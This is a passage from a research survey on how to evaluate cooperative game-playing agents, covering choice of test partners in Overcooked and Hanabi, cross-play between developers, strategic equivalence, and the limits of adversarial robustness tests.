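The extra practice almost closes the gap in the separated kitchen, but in the ring it reduces it only from 118 to 71. Cooks can walk around the ring in either direction, so part of the remaining gap may come from real conventions. The extra practice can also remove some conventions. If A can see which way its partner is walking, practice from enough situations may teach it to go either way, and the test would then put a rival convention in the bottom row of the first table.

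Testing from the middle of a game has complications too. Nobody can finish a soup in the last few timesteps, so the developer has to compare situations with the same amount of time left. And a ruined kitchen may be A's fault or the result of two incompatible recipes. To find the cause, the developer could train new partners from several points in the same game, see where the best achievable score drops, and look at the moves just before the drop.

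Watching the agents can be enough to detect crude sabotage, as when Lauffer and colleagues saw cooks standing in front of the plate dispenser. But the same behaviour can come from different training objectives, as with the robot chef. These tests can show what τ does to its partners. To find out whether a reward for low cross-play caused that behaviour, the developer would have to train the team again without the reward.

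### Whether test partners predict new ones

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests Hanabi agents with imitations of human players. It calls the choice of test partners a central issue and finds no standard way to evaluate agents that have to work with people. The choice of partners can determine which method wins. Suppose agent P scores 9 with partners from self-play and 3 with all others, while agent Q scores 6 with everyone. If 80% of the test partners come from self-play, P averages 7.8 and beats Q. If only 20% do, P averages 4.2 and loses.

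Wang, Nativi and colleagues found signs of this in their own results. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with self-play partners, did especially well with the self-play agents in ROTATE's test set. The researchers think this is because those agents resemble its training partners. CoMeDi roughly matched ROTATE in the ring and the separated kitchen, but mostly because it scored highly with the self-play agents.

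Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, built a test set meant to avoid the problem:

1. **Train candidates with preferences.** Each candidate earns the game's normal reward plus bonuses or penalties for certain events, such as picking up a plate. Its partner earns only the normal reward. Keeping the normal reward in both cases discourages sabotage.
2. **Pick candidates that need different partners.** The program counts the events in each partner's games and picks a set of candidates whose partners behave as differently as possible. It then adds earlier, weaker copies of these candidates.
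3. **Compare with the best partner.** The ego agent's result is its score divided by the score of the trained partner. The final figure averages the middle half of these ratios.

Step 2 measures variety with a determinant. If θ₁ and θ₂ list the event counts for two partners, the determinant is

|θ₁|² × |θ₂|² − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

This is 0 if the partners do the same things in the same proportions. For lists of a given length, it is largest when the partners have no events in common.

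Wang, Zhang and colleagues then ranked five training methods by their results with people and by their results with each kind of test partner. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical:

| Test partners | Ring | Central counter |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Programs that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Self-play agents predicted people's rankings poorly. In the kitchen with a central counter, they ranked COLE first, while people ranked it fourth. The correlations also overstate agreement, because every ranking put the self-play method last. Without that method, the self-play test partners' correlation with people's ranking in this kitchen falls from 0.10 to −0.80, meaning they rank the other four methods in nearly the reverse of people's order.

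ZSC-Eval's partners did better, but the evidence covers only two kitchens and five methods. The partners may also be biased toward one of those methods, HSP, which trains its agents with partners that have hidden reward functions. That seems very similar to step 1. HSP came second in the ring with ZSC-Eval's partners and third with people. One swap in the rankings is weak evidence of bias, but a fair test of HSP would still need partners made in some other way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to choose the events by hand and that event rewards may not cover everyone an agent will meet.

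Results also depend on the skill of the test partners. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues split their partners by self-play score, the ego agents fell further short of the best possible result with the stronger half, and larger training populations helped less, which a test set full of weak partners would hide.

### The same method from different developers

Researchers who study zero-shot coordination want to know whether agents from separate developers can work together when the developers agree only on a training method. They usually test this by running one program several times with different random seeds. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested how reliable this shortcut is. They made 22 versions of Other-Play by changing the network type, weight initialization, learning-rate schedule and similar details. They trained eight agents with each version, 176 in all, to play Yokai, a cooperative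 game recently introduced as an alternative to Hanabi.

The researchers dropped the half of the versions that scored too low in self-play. Among the other 11, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94), so the data show no meaningful difference.

This result supports the shortcut, but the test was narrow. It covered one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one method of zero-shot coordination. The researchers did not test more because training a single agent took up to nine hours on a graphics processor. One team also wrote every version, whereas separate developers might disagree about something more basic, such as which symmetries Other-Play should use.

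Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, changed the training method as well and got a much worse result. In Hanabi, agents from off-belief learning did well with each other but badly with agents from two ordinary self-play methods. The researchers then let agents go on learning with a frozen partner and measured

adaptation regret = 25 × number of games − total score in those games

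where 25 is the maximum score in a game. Agents needed millions of games to adapt to partners from other methods, far too many for practice with a person. Independent Q-learning, a basic self-play method, often adapted as quickly as off-belief learning. With the most varied set of partners, the two started level. The basic method was ahead after about 20,000 games, and off-belief learning had overtaken it by about 200,000. One of the test partners was itself an off-belief agent, which Nekoei and colleagues say helps explain the higher final score.

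The two studies are compatible. Wolski and colleagues show that changes to the details of one method may do little harm, while Nekoei and colleagues show that agents trained by different methods can fail when they play together. The second result depends on who counts as a partner. Self-play agents in Hanabi use private codes that no stranger could be expected to know at first, so failing with them matters less if the agent will only play with people.

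A stronger test would exclude some training methods entirely when designing a test set of partners. The designers would use the set to rank, say, 20 ego agents and publish the ranking. Others would then rank the same agents by pairing them with people and with partners trained by the excluded methods. If the rankings agreed in several games, the test set would be a reasonable substitute for new partners.

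### How much coordination Overcooked needs

Testing a policy with even a good set of partners reveals little about its ability to coordinate if the game hardly requires coordination. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by defining two partners as *strategically equivalent* if the same policies are best responses to both. For example, a driver needs to know which side of the road others use, but not where they are going.

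Their example is a cooperative game with these rewards:

| | Partner: C | Partner: D | Partner: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent: A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent: B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the partner plays D with probability d, A averages 1 − d and B averages d. The agent should therefore play A when d is below 0.5, B when d is above 0.5, and either when d is exactly 0.5. The partner has infinitely many policies, but they fall into three groups according to the agent's best response, and the agent doesn't need to know whether its partner prefers C or E.

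The fewer groups a game has, the less an agent needs to know about its partner. *Who Needs to Know?* presents an algorithm that finds the groups in longer games and applies it to Overcooked. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Overcooked policies need only trivial coordination to succeed. The cooks see the whole kitchen, so a good cook can usually respond to what its partner is doing without agreeing on anything beforehand.

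That describes what an ideal cook would need, but trained cooks can fall short of it. For example, the self-play cook that could only pass its partner clockwise failed in the simplest kitchen. The algorithm also considers only partners who play a best response to some policy, so its results do not cover beginners or saboteurs.

In ZSC-Eval, training methods differed little in the separated kitchen and Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play did well. They differed more in kitchens with several recipes or where the cooks had to pass ingredients both ways. In most kitchens, adding training partners clearly helped only when there were several recipes. Two methods with equal scores in an easy kitchen may therefore differ a lot in a harder one.

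*OvercookedV2* makes the game harder. Cooks see only nearby squares, the recipe can change, and one cook may know something that the other has to find out. In some kitchens, the cooks have to work out how to communicate during the game, because no fixed policy works with every partner. Training from many situations was not enough in the new kitchens, and although Other-Play could improve the results, every method tested struggled in many of them. These kitchens would be better than the cramped one for comparing rational and competent adversaries.

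### Whether a failed attack shows robustness

A learned attack gives only a lower bound on the worst possible loss, so a failed attack does not show that a victim is robust. One attack left STORM's self-play victim with 0.96, but another attack found a flaw that the first had missed. In Go, new attackers beat defences that had stopped earlier ones.

When the adversary is supposed to be rational, this lower bound holds only if it actually is. Rational policy gradient does not guarantee that, so the victim's loss can be real but larger than any rational partner would cause. A successful attack therefore needs a check that the adversary is a reasonable partner for at least one other policy. If an attack fails, there should be evidence that the search was good.

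One way to get that evidence is to plant a flaw in a victim and count how often the attack finds it. Lauffer and colleagues' attack on the self-play cook had a 40% success rate. If each run had the same chance of finding the planted flaw, five independent runs would all miss it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). This estimate does not apply to flaws that are harder to find. In very small games, a program can calculate the worst rational partner exactly, which shows how much the learned attacks miss. In larger games, the best available evidence is a long series of failed attacks by people who did not build the defence.

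Regret adds a second source of error, because the trained partner may fall short of the best possible one. If it does so by e points, then, apart from chance variation in the scores,

estimated regret = true regret − e

The error is largest with teammates who are hard to learn to work with. Suppose the best partner for such a teammate scores 100, the trained partner scores 40 and the ego agent scores 50. The true regret is 100 − 50 = 50, but the estimate is 40 − 50 = −10. A search for high regret would instead choose a teammate with a true regret of 10 and an accurate estimate, although the ego agent has much less to learn from that teammate.

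The same error makes finished agents look better than they are. Many tests divide the ego agent's score by the trained partner's, which gives 125% in this example instead of 50%. Wang, Nativi and colleagues raise the upper limit whenever any partner in the evaluation beats it, which would lower the figure to 100%, still twice the correct value. All the agents in a comparison share the same limit, so their order with this teammate is correct. But the teammate gets too much weight in the overall average, which can change the final ranking. Training several new partners for each test teammate and keeping the best score would reduce the error.

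### Small games, small networks and language models

Most of the evidence on cooperative adversaries comes from small games and small networks. Lauffer and colleagues used networks with two layers of 64 units in Overcooked and STORM, and two layers of 512 in their reduced versions of Hanabi. ZSC-Eval includes a somewhat larger test, a football scenario in which three players attack against one defender and a goalkeeper. Self-play reached 20% of the best partner's score there, and six other methods reached 66% to 81%. The methods ranked in a similar order in Overcooked, which suggests that some results carry over, at least to another game with a short list of possible moves.

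Language models could behave quite differently, because they have already learned many human conventions before they play. Researchers have begun to test them in cooperative games. *VS-Bench* (2025) puts vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, into a shortened Overcooked. The models see a picture of the kitchen with a legend, and have 50 timesteps to make and serve soups that each cook for five. Like Hayler and colleagues' game with the light switch, this measures how well existing models coordinate, not whether practice with rational or competent adversaries would improve them.

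The checks for sabotage would also take a lot of compute with language models. In Overcooked, training a new partner can take millions of timesteps, and a frozen language model would have to choose a move at each one.
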